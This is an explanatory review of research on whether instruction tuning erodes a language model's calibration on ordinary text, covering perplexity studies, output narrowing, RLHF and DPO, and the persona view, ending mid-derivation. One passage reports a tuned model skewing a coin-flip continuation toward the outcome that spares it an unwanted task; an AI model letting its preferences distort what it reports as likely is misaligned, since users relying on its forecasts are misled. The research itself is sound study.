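# Do instruction-tuned language models still model the distribution of text? What the calibration of next-token probabilities shows

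## What it means for a language model to model text

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers build today's chat assistants from such models in two steps. They first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which produces a *tuned model*. The base model's probabilities estimate how real documents continue. It is less obvious what a tuned model's probabilities estimate, and researchers disagree about how much of the base model's knowledge of ordinary text survives the second step. Much of the evidence concerns calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, events that a calibrated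 forecaster gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

### From tokens to whole texts

The pieces of text are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are split into more tokens. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Given the beginning of a text, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one and form the next-token distribution. In the textbook's example, the probabilities after "so long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the" and 0.15 for "your". To generate text, software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Before the draw, a setting called temperature can sharpen the probabilities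 (below 1), flatten them (above 1) or leave them unchanged (at 1).

Suppose the draw gives "all", and the model now puts 0.77 on "the". The probability that "all the" follows the original five words is then 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a text of any length:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The probability of a document is exactly the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it (the chain rule of probability). A model that predicts only one token at a time therefore assigns a probability to every possible document, and if all its next-token distributions were right, its document probabilities would be right too.

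A language model's probabilities are right when they match the *text distribution*, the probabilities with which real texts continue a given beginning. Researchers can't measure these directly. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* that even the entire web is too small for counting how often each word follows a long phrase, because people keep writing new sentences. Each document shows only the continuation its author chose, not the others that might have followed, so every test of a text model has to average over many positions in many documents.

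### Cross-entropy, entropy and perplexity

The standard average is *cross-entropy*, the mean over all positions of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token that had probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one that had 0.5 adds 0.69, and one that had 0.01 adds 4.6. The exponential of the cross-entropy is the *perplexity*, and lower values of both are better. A perplexity of 3 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among three tokens.

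Cross-entropy is also the loss that developers minimise when they train a base model, and it has a property on which much of the later argument depends. Write p for the true distribution and q for the model's. Then

H(p, q) = −Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The term H(p) is the *entropy* of the text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The term D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution q is from the true distribution p. Because log z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1, the sum Σ p log(q/p) is at most zero. So D is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, which means that expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

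Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace proper scoring rules to meteorology, where the worry was that forecasters might improve their scores by misstating their beliefs. A score that rules this out is *proper*, and a proper loss is a training loss with the same feature. Suppose a beginning continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time. A model that puts 70% on the first continuation has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.61. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 90% it is 0.76. Now suppose we instead draw one continuation from the model and award a point if it is the one that occurs. If the model puts probability q on the likelier continuation, the expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which rises until q reaches 100%. This scheme is not proper, because it pushes the model towards certainty about a continuation that is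 only likely.

Entropy can also describe the model's own distribution, where it measures how spread out the predictions are, regardless of their accuracy. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) call a model entropy calibrated when the entropy of the text it generates equals its cross-entropy on human text. An overconfident model has low entropy and high cross-entropy, but base models tend to have entropy above their cross-entropy. In models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, Cao and colleagues found that entropy per token rises as a generated text gets longer, while the loss on human text stays flat or falls slightly. They attribute the rise to errors that accumulate once the model generates an odd token and has to continue text unlike its training documents. On ordinary prose, entropy rose almost as much in larger models as in smaller ones. It therefore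 matters whether an experiment measures predictions on human documents or on the model's own output, since a base model can be accurate on human documents even if its entropy rises as it generates text.

### Calibration

Cross-entropy is a single overall score, so it does not show whether a model's probabilities match how often its predictions come true. Calibration is the degree to which they match. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a calibrated predictor as one that is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, 30% of the time when its confidence is 30%, and so on. To test calibration, a researcher sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then computes each bin's average confidence and the share of its predictions that came true. A *reliability diagram* plots that share against the average confidence. A calibrated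 model's points lie on the diagonal, while points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence.

If a bin holds 100 predictions, all made at 90%, and 75 are right, its point lies 15 percentage points below the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. If the test has 1,000 predictions and the bins holding the other 900 have no gap, the ECE is 0.1 × 15, or 1.5 percentage points.

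ECE is convenient but can mislead. Its value depends on where the researcher draws the bins, and overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also note that a predictor can push ECE towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. The *Brier score* avoids this problem. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and it is proper. For the bin above, it is 0.21. Moving all 100 predictions down to 75% reduces the bin's ECE to zero but lowers its Brier score only to 0.1875, a drop equal to the square of the 15-point gap (0.0225). The Brier score stays well above zero because the predictor gives the same probability to the 75 right answers and the 25 wrong ones.

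A language model can also be calibrated and almost useless. One example is a model that ignores the context and gives each word its overall frequency. In the text of Jurafsky and Martin's book, that is about 6% for "the", 3% for "of" and 0.03% for "however". On a long test document with the same word frequencies, "the" will make up 6% of the next words, as predicted, and the same holds for every other word. But a sentence drawn from a model of this kind trained on Shakespeare begins "To him swallowed confess hear both." Jurafsky and Martin trained a similar model on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and measured a perplexity of 962 on other articles from the paper, compared with 109 for a model that uses the two preceding words.

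A text model can get worse in two ways. It can use the context less well while its probabilities stay calibrated on average, or it can still use the context well while its probabilities become too high or too low. Both raise cross-entropy. Adjusting the temperature is a rough way to tell them apart. If rescaling the tuned model's probabilities with a single temperature brings its cross-entropy back to the base model's level, most of the increase came from miscalibration, because rescaling cannot restore an ordering of tokens that tuning has changed.

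### Calibrated against what

The definition of calibration does not specify what counts as the outcome. Work on language models uses three kinds of outcome, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

One way to test a language model's calibration is to compare its probabilities with the next token in real documents. If the model is calibrated, tokens it gives a probability of 30% appear about 30% of the time. The correct token is whatever the writer wrote, even if it is part of a false statement or a spelling mistake.

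A model's confidence can also be compared with the correctness of its answers, which is called *answer calibration*. In a multiple-choice test, the confidence is the probability the model assigns to the letter A, B, C or D. Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, draw 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and group those that mean the same. The largest group's share of the answers is the model's confidence, and the agreement between that confidence and accuracy is *semantic calibration*. A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence in words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model may be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in its stated confidence, or the reverse.

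The remaining target is a known distribution, such as the rolls of a fair die, or a human one, such as the replies to a survey. If 60% of respondents agree with a statement, a model standing in for them should agree 60% of the time. A model that always agrees gives the majority's answer but fails to represent the 40% who did not agree.

The probability a model should give an answer depends on what that probability is meant to represent. Suppose that when people on a web forum are asked for the capital of Australia, 30% of the replies are "Sydney", while 40% of people in a survey believe it is Sydney. A model would give "Sydney" 30% if it were calibrated to the forum, 40% if it were calibrated to the survey, and ideally 0% if the probability represented confidence that the answer is correct, since the capital is Canberra.

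Predicting the text and predicting the correct answer coincide in one common setting, which is probably why people confuse them. When a prompt contains several correctly solved exam questions followed by a new one, a document of that kind continues with the right answer. The probability a model gives the letter "B" is then both a prediction of the text and a measure of confidence that B is correct. A base model that is calibrated on tokens can therefore look calibrated on answers too. OpenAI's calibration plots of GPT-4 before and after tuning use this multiple-choice setting, so they are weak evidence about its predictions of ordinary prose.

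### How developers tune a base model

"Tuned" covers several kinds of training, only some of which use a proper loss. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing a *matched pair*, a base model and the tuned model made from it, on the same test. But many tuned models have been through more than one kind of training, and a before-and-after comparison doesn't show which kind had the effect.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues next-token prediction on a collection of instructions with example responses, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The loss is still cross-entropy and still proper, but the target has changed. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model trains only on the tokens of the response, with the instruction as context. The loss is lowest when the model matches the way the example responses are written, and it doesn't measure how well the model predicts the text of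 newspapers or novels.

*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the usual steps of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rank pairs of outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce outputs with high predicted reward. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the model close to its state after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The reward is not a proper loss, since it depends on how good an output is rather than how often people would write it, so only the penalty keeps the probabilities near their old values.

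*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) drops the reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Its loss depends on how much training has changed the relative probability of the two responses, not on how often either occurs in real text. DPO is therefore not proper in the sense that matters here, even though its loss looks much like a supervised one.

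*Reinforcement learning on checkable answers* rewards the model for correct answers to tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can mark the result. This is close to the one-point scheme above. If an answer is right 70% of the time and no better one is available, the model earns the most reward by giving it every time. Nakkiran and colleagues see no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or this method, though their theory does not rule it out.

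### Two meanings of "world model"

The phrase "world model" has two senses in this debate. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses "world modelling" to mean the ability to predict what comes next in arbitrary documents. The world here is text, and perplexity tests this ability directly.

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model as a representation of the things that produce the data. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can recover the robot's place on the floor plan from the network's internal activity. An equally simple function must not be able to recover it from the raw images, because in that case the network would have learned nothing. Researchers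 look for such representations with *probes*, small functions trained on a network's internal activity.

The best-known test case is the board game Othello. Researchers train a network to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, then test whether it also keeps track of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models this way and concluded that they do, matching the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retests the original Othello network by a stricter standard, subtracting what a probe could predict about the board without working out which discs have flipped. The claim that the network tracks the board holds up better when the probe labels discs relative to the player whose turn it is than when it labels them black or white.

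A language model can have a world model of text without having a model of the world that text describes, and vice versa. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a lookup table could predict every board state in tic-tac-toe, and it would be odd to credit the table with a model of the game. Conversely, a tuned model might still represent who is speaking in a story and what has happened so far, even if its output probabilities no longer match any body of writing. Poor perplexity after tuning is therefore direct evidence against a world model of text, but much weaker evidence against a model of the world that text describes.

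The literature contains three views of what tuning does. The first, which Li, Shi and colleagues defend for RLHF, is that tuning destroys part of the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The second is that tuning changes what the probabilities mean, from a forecast of how a document will continue to a choice of what the assistant should write. The third, which Nakkiran and colleagues have developed furthest, is that the effect depends on the training loss, so calibration should survive training with a proper loss but there is no reason to count on it otherwise.

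## The view that tuning costs a model its grasp of ordinary text

The argument that tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text begins with *Predicting vs. Acting*, which Li and colleagues published in July 2024. They call base models world models of text and tuned models agent models, because developers tune the latter to achieve a goal, such as giving a helpful answer, rather than to predict text. They claim that a model loses some of its ability to predict as it learns to act, and that better tuning methods may never fully prevent this loss.

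The experiments compare base models from two families, Meta's Llama 2 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, with reward-tuned versions of the same models. Developers have since replaced all of these with much better models, so how much the results matter now depends largely on whether they hold for newer ones.

### Predicting other people's text

The basic measurement is perplexity on existing text. Li and colleagues measured it on nine corpora. Three resemble the base models' training data (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers), two contain news stories and papers that appeared after the models were built, one contains instructions with responses, and three contain chat conversations. The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine.

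The base models' better predictions of web pages and papers are unsurprising, since tuning deliberately moves a model away from such text. The base models also predicted chat conversations better, which is more informative because tuning prepares a model for that kind of exchange. A likely reason is that reward-based tuning favours responses that score well, while a chat corpus contains responses of every quality.

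To test whether tuned models still carry the statistics of ordinary text in their weights, Li and colleagues trained both members of each matched pair further on each corpus and compared them again. The tuned models still did worse than the base models, even on the instruction and chat corpora. But the base models were already ahead when this extra training began, so the remaining gap shows only that the lost ability is not trivial to recover. Li and colleagues claim no more than that, and they leave open whether the information is still in the weights.

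Overconfidence alone could also raise perplexity, even if the model still ranks the candidate tokens in the right order. Li and colleagues tested this with the Shannon game, which measures how many wrong candidates a model ranks above the real next token, regardless of the size of the probabilities. They ran it on LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages in which the final word depends on the broader context.

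| Llama 2 model | Exact matches (%) | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.41 | 7.62 |
| 7B tuned | 56.70 | 9.99 |
| 70B base | 67.60 | 6.18 |
| 70B tuned | 66.47 | 8.64 |

The smaller tuned model gets the final word right much less often than its base model. At 70 billion parameters the exact matches barely fall, but the average number of wrong guesses still rises by 40%, so the tuned model must be ranking the right word further down in the passages it gets wrong. Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking, so the result rules out the simplest defence of tuned models, that they have only become overconfident. But the test covers only one word per passage, in one genre and one model family, and a few passages where the right word ranks hundreds of places down could change the average a lot.

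Later work has repeated the perplexity result. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) measured perplexity per word on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code, papers and encyclopaedia articles. Tuning raised it from 9.86 to 13.91 for Llama 2 7B and from 9.80 to 12.76 for the newer OLMo 2 7B. In both families, the 13B base model's perplexity is only about 1 lower than the 7B base model's, so tuning changes perplexity considerably more than nearly doubling the model's size does.

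The loss is uneven. Tjuatja and Neubig also searched automatically for kinds of words in context that one model predicts clearly better than the other. They found 26 between Llama 2 7B and its chat version. The chat version was better on 17 of these, including many features of narrative style, web markup and certain grammatical constructions. The base model was better on source attributions and archival formatting. The tuned OLMo 2 was better at finishing set phrases such as "have a word with".

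A model can do better on most of these categories and still have worse perplexity, because logarithmic loss rises steeply when the model gives a low probability to the word that occurs. Raising that word's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces the loss by 0.41 nats, while lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005 adds 2.3. If tuning led a model to give conventional phrasing more probability, its loss would fall a little on many words and rise a lot on a few. This explanation fits what Tjuatja and Neubig found, but they did not test it, and a count of categories does not show how much text each one covers.

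*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) extends the comparison to 28 models, including OLMo 3, and to professional short stories. Each model scored the author's next sentence and a continuation of the same length that it had generated itself. The author's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising, measured by average negative log-probability. Instruction-tuned and reasoning models had significantly larger gaps than their base models. The gap is a ratio, so it also grows when a model becomes more certain of its own text without becoming worse at predicting the author's. The results are therefore better evidence that tuned models concentrate their probability than that they predict human fiction less well.

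*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports a similar gap on human dialogue. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) also found that tuned models predict people's responses in psychology experiments less well than base models do, and that the gap is larger in newer generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

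### Certainty about its own text

Tuned models are far more certain about text they have generated than about text from other sources. Li and colleagues found that when tuned models processed their own output, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the average was well below 0.7, both on human text and on their own output.

They also counted how many tokens in the vocabulary received a probability above one in a hundred million. On its own output, a tuned model put far fewer tokens above that threshold than a base model did, but on human text it put slightly more. Lowering the temperature would not produce this pattern, because it would reduce the count on human text too. The narrowing caused by tuning therefore depends heavily on the preceding text.

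Li and colleagues found that repetitive output alone did not explain the tuned model's greater confidence. To compare the models on similarly varied text, they used *nucleus sampling*, which draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value p. With p at 0.7 for the base model and 0.9 for the tuned one, the two produced a similar variety of short phrases. The base model was still less confident, even on text made by always taking its most likely token.

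Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, studied the same effect in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen models. (Holtzman also co-wrote *Predicting vs. Acting*.) They measured the *branching factor*, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token as a model generates text, or roughly the number of next tokens the model is choosing among. Tuning cuts it by a factor of two to five overall, and by up to ten at the start of a response, for instance from 12 to 1.2.

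But some narrowing happens without tuning. The branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer, even in base models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the opening of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as generation continued, in both base and tuned models. Tuning lowers the starting level and makes the early fall steeper. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found that entropy rises as a base model's text gets longer. The sampling method probably explains the difference, because Yang and colleagues used nucleus sampling with p at 0.9, which removes most of the odd tokens that Cao and colleagues blame for the rise.

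Yang and colleagues also looked at which stage of tuning causes the narrowing, using models whose developers had released intermediate versions. In one series, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered the branching factor on a story-writing task from 4.05 to 2.35, and either of two reward-based methods then lowered it only to 2.17. SFT also had the larger effect in OLMo 2 7B (a 42% drop, against 20% for DPO), but DPO had the larger effect in the 13B model. *Predicting vs. Acting* attributes its results to RLHF, but comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't separate the effect of the reward stage from that of the SFT that usually comes before it. And since SFT has a proper loss, some of the narrowing may reflect example responses that vary less than web pages do.

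Tuning recipes have also changed. The Olmo 3 models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finished training with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with no penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Results from Llama 2 are therefore a poor guide to how much current tuning narrows a model, which may be more or less than they suggest.

### Anchor spans and thinking ahead

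To see which text the concentrated probability falls on, Li and colleagues gave Llama 2 models 80 prompts and drew 100 responses to each, using the two sampling settings that equalise the variety of short phrases. In the tuned model's responses, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60 of the 100 on average. About a quarter of the responses shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. So the tuned model's responses repeat long stretches word for word and vary freely in between.

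To check whether the sequences come in the same order, Li and colleagues aligned the 100 responses to each prompt using a program that biologists use to line up related proteins. They picked out *anchor spans*, passages of at least 30 characters that occur at the same aligned position in at least 20% of the responses. When the prompt asks for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all the tuned model's responses contain several long anchor spans in the same order. The base model's responses to the prompts they charted have no such shared structure. The tuned model's responses overlap most near the beginning and the end.

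Li and colleagues interpret anchor spans as an implicit blueprint, meaning that the tuned model not only chooses the next token but also steers towards passages from which it can reliably continue. But the responses would also line up if tuning made a stock sentence very likely at each stage of an answer, even if nothing inside the network represented the later sentences in advance.

In the next experiment, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal activity of Llama 2 7B at layer 28 of 32 to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. The probes were more accurate on the tuned model, which could mean that it plans further ahead. It could equally mean that the tuned model's text is easier to predict by any method, and Li and colleagues themselves say that tuned models generate more predictable text.

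*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal test to check whether the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, plan later tokens. A token counts as planned only if an internal feature points to it before the model generates it, and if suppressing that feature early removes the token and changes those leading up to it. In one task, the model had to write code that sorts pairs by their second element. A feature for the "1" that selects this element was active several tokens before the model generated the "1". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed.

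By this standard, the tuned model plans in some coding tasks and improvises in others. The base model also plans, but less successfully, and Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning refines an existing ability rather than creating it. Their comparison probably favors the tuned model, because they chose tasks it had solved. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that a model starts to plan ahead only when it learns to act.

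More recent evidence supports the idea that tuned models depend on a small stock of response patterns. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), the responses of instruction-tuned models from three families became 17% to 48% worse when a constraint stopped the models from using certain key tokens. The base models' responses ranged from 11% worse to 7% better. The paper attributes this fragility to tuning, which it says teaches a narrow set of good response templates and leaves a model with few alternatives when it can't use them. Habit and planning would explain the fragility equally well.

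The probes also predicted the tuned model's future tokens from the base model's internal activity better than they predicted the base model's future tokens from the tuned model's activity. Li and colleagues suggest that a tuned model's output is roughly a subset of what the base model could have written. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found a similar asymmetry in reinforcement learning on checkable answers. As training went on, the tuned model's solutions to mathematics problems became more likely under the base model, while the base model's original solutions, correct or not, became less likely under the tuned one. This kind of tuning seems to select from what the base model already produces and make the rest less likely.

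### Why the trade-off might be fundamental

Li and colleagues go beyond describing particular models and argue that a network of fixed capacity will always face some trade-off between predicting and acting, whatever the tuning method.

Their argument starts with the problems that arise when a base model is used to act. A prompt almost never fully determines the text that should follow, so a base model samples one of many documents that might begin that way. Base models also depend heavily on the last few sentences, because in human writing these usually predict the next word better than distant context does. A single incoherent token can therefore disrupt the rest of a long response.

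The risk grows with length. Suppose each token has a probability e of being a serious error, independently of the others. The probability of at least one error in n tokens is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 300, about the length of a short answer, the chance of at least one error is 95%. With e = 0.001 it is still 26%. (Li and colleagues print the formula as 1 − P(error)^ℓ, where ℓ is the length. This must be a mistake, since it would make a rare error almost certain in a text of one token.) They add that the true rate is probably higher, because a model that has made one error then builds on it. But the formula also ignores that a model can correct a mistake and still reach a good answer.

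They then put the point in the terms of reinforcement learning, using the Bellman equation for the value V of a situation s:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here R is the immediate reward for taking action a, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. If every action leads to the same spread of outcomes, the choice of action doesn't affect what follows, so planning is pointless. If the agent can choose its next situation, it does at least as well as an agent that gets a random one, because an average over possible outcomes can't exceed the best of them.

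When a language model generates text, most of the randomness comes from its own later draws. A model that will draw from a wide distribution fifty tokens later can't reliably reach any particular outcome. Training for reward should therefore favour passages that have earned reward before and can be continued safely, and Li and colleagues think this is why anchor spans appear. They expect other methods that turn a next-token predictor into an agent to have the same effect.

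Unlike an agent, which has to make its own future predictable, a text model has to preserve the uncertainty in real text. When real documents continue one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, a model that assigns those probabilities has an expected loss of 0.61, as before. An agent that assigns 99% to the likelier continuation has an expected loss of 1.39.

### Where the argument falls short

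The claim that agents must be predictable is too general. In hide-and-seek, a player who favours one hiding place loses to any opponent who notices. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had Llama 3.1 models play the game against a program that could see the probabilities of their next move. A perfectly random player would win about 86% of rounds and lose 14%, for a net score of about 71. The 70B base model scored 51, a version with only supervised fine-tuning scored 6, and Meta's own tuned version scored −38.

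West and Potts take this as further evidence of a trade-off, since the models that do best on standard benchmarks tend to do worst here. The result also weakens the theoretical argument that acting well means narrowing one's future, which is not always true, because good play in such a game needs a wide distribution over moves. Tuned models may be narrow because developers mostly reward tasks with a right answer or a preferred style.

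The argument has a larger gap. It shows that one distribution can't do both jobs in the same context, because a model can't give the same two continuations both 70/30 and 99/1 after the same beginning. But the jobs seldom share a context. An assistant receives its input inside a *chat template*, a set of special markers that show where each turn begins and ends, and a newspaper article has no such markers. A network's output depends on its context, so one set of weights could in principle give narrow distributions after a chat template and wide ones in the middle of an article. Base models already give a very narrow distribution after "The capital of France is" and a very wide one after "Once upon a time there was a".

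Li and colleagues ask why a world model can't just act when someone asks it to, and they answer that prompts leave too much unspecified. This is a good reason to train a model to act, but not a reason why the training should affect its predictions for documents outside the chat template.

Several findings suggest that tuned models do switch to some extent. *As a Language Model* (2026) compares the same weights with and without the chat template, and finds that the template switches the voice in which a model talks about itself. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) reviews work that locates much of what chat tuning adds at the template's tokens. Laubrock also swapped internal states between versions of a model as it read a text and then judged whether a human wrote it. From the middle layers on, swapping the states at positions after the text transferred the effect of tuning, while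 swapping those of the text itself did not. In the earlier layers of one of the two models tested, the text's states also contributed. The token counts of Li and colleagues are consistent with these results, since their tuned models' predictions narrowed on the models' own output but not on human text.

Tuned models predict ordinary documents less well than base models do, so the switch is not complete. But the usual tuning methods do little to preserve that ability. SFT trains only on example responses. The penalty in RLHF compares the model with an earlier version on its responses to the training prompts, so its predictions on newspaper text can drift without increasing the penalty. The measured decline therefore shows what happens when tuning doesn't protect the ability, and doesn't establish that the decline is unavoidable.

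The argument therefore depends on fixed capacity to get from a claim about one distribution to a claim about one set of weights. If a network had room for only one of the two abilities, learning to act would make it worse at prediction. Recent work on efficient training makes this hard to believe for at least one kind of tuning, reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used it to bring a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while training only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score, but these were still tiny compared with the whole network. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* finds that training small add-on matrices can match training every weight, and likewise concludes that reinforcement learning needs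 very little capacity.

These results concern reasoning tasks, and learning an assistant's manners and style may take more of a model's capacity. A small update can also have a large side effect. Temperature, for example, is a single number, and changing it alters every probability a model gives. So tuning could badly damage a model's grasp of ordinary text while using almost none of its capacity. But that damage would come from how developers train the model, and they could in principle avoid it.

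Yang and colleagues now favour a milder account of the narrowing, in which tuning mostly steers a model towards continuations that already vary little in the base model. They let the Llama 3 70B base model write responses, and whenever its most likely token had a low probability, a small tuned model supplied one word. These interventions came mostly early in the response and brought the branching factor down towards that of a tuned model. On this account, once a response opens with a word such as "Sure", what follows is nearly certain under the base model too. This explains the narrow responses well, but not why tuned models predict existing documents less well, since those documents don't begin that way.

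To address the trade-off, Li and colleagues propose a system that decides when to call a world model and when to call an agent model, and uses the world model as a simulator to help the agent choose what to do. Using two models makes sense even if the trade-off isn't fundamental, because today's base models predict text better than tuned ones. To test whether two models are necessary, a researcher could train a single network to both predict text and act as an agent, with a marker for each job, and compare its perplexity on ordinary documents with that of a base model of the same size.

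## The view that tuning turns a forecast into a choice of what to say

On the second view of tuning, a base model's probability estimates how likely a piece of text is to come next, while a tuned model's probability is how often the assistant will give that response. A tuned model that gives 99% to a continuation found in only 70% of real documents is a poor forecaster, but it may no longer be forecasting. Its narrow distribution would then reflect a settled choice of what to output, and the network may still represent the alternatives and how likely each is.

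Suppose a calibrated base model gives 80% to answer A and 20% to answer B. Few people want an assistant that gives A to 80% of users and B to the rest. They want it to always answer A or, better, to say "probably A". If the model samples its answer, it is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 80% of the time, but it now puts 100% on those answers, so its point on a reliability diagram falls 20 percentage points below the diagonal. The change improves accuracy but worsens answer calibration, even though the model may still have all the information it had before, just as a student who writes A in an exam may think A is only 80% likely.

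Low entropy in the output isn't enough to confirm this explanation, because a model would always answer A whether it still represented A as only 60% likely or had lost all trace of B. The view also covers only what a model does when it answers as an assistant, so it doesn't explain why tuned models predict newspaper articles and web pages less well.

### A forecast of one character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops a version of this view in which the tuned model still forecasts text. To predict speeches, novels and forum arguments, a base model has to model the people who write and appear in them. The paper calls these modelled characters personas. A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if its prompt is a transcript in which a helpful "Assistant" answers a user. On this account, tuning refines the model's representation of that character.

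The strictest form of the idea, called "fine-tuning = conditioning", treats every training example as evidence about who is writing. Tuning gives more weight to hypotheses about the writer that predicted the example response and less to the others, and the tuned model forecasts text from the revised mixture.

Forecasting what a character will say and choosing an answer often produce the same probabilities. A good forecast of someone who always gives the more likely answer puts nearly 100% on that answer. A tuned model could therefore be well calibrated about what the Assistant will write and badly overconfident about whether its answer is correct. The persona account also fits supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which involves no reward. SFT caused most of the narrowing in some of the models Yang and colleagues measured, and a forecast of a narrower group of writers would explain that without any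 choice of what to say.

Marks and colleagues report that tuned models write much like base models when the input is not a chat. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat template, Claude Opus 4.6 continued as though the sentence were a string in a programming notebook, closing the quotation mark and filling in the file's metadata instead of writing a poem. But this is an impression from samples, and the perplexity results are evidence against it.

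They also describe an experiment that counts against the strict version of this view. The input is a user's message announcing a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the assistant must solve a dice problem, and if it lands tails, the assistant must write a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stops at "it came up", still inside the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, which changed the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, the tuned model put far more probability on the outcome that led to the task it prefers, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

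The Assistant doesn't control the coin and isn't the one speaking, so neither a choice of words nor a forecast of the Assistant's words explains the result. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or that tuning may make the model assign higher probability to stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. They conclude that "fine-tuning = conditioning" is somewhat too strong. The second suggestion would reconcile the result with the forecasting account, but a hypothesis about the implied story could do the same for almost any result, which makes the account hard to test.

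### What reward and a penalty do to the probabilities

The view has an exact version for reward-based tuning. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) first consider training for reward alone. The optimal model then puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or divides it among several that tie. They call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every response, because any probability on a lower-reward response reduces the average reward.

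RLHF adds the penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let π₀ be the model before reward training, π the model after it, r(x) the reward for response x, and b the weight of the penalty. Training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − b Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x))

The reward can move inside the logarithm, since r(x) equals b log exp(r(x)/b):

J(π) = −b Σ π(x) log( π(x) / [π₀(x) exp(r(x)/b)] )

The product in square brackets doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

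π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z

Substituting this gives

J(π) = b log Z − b D(π‖π\*)

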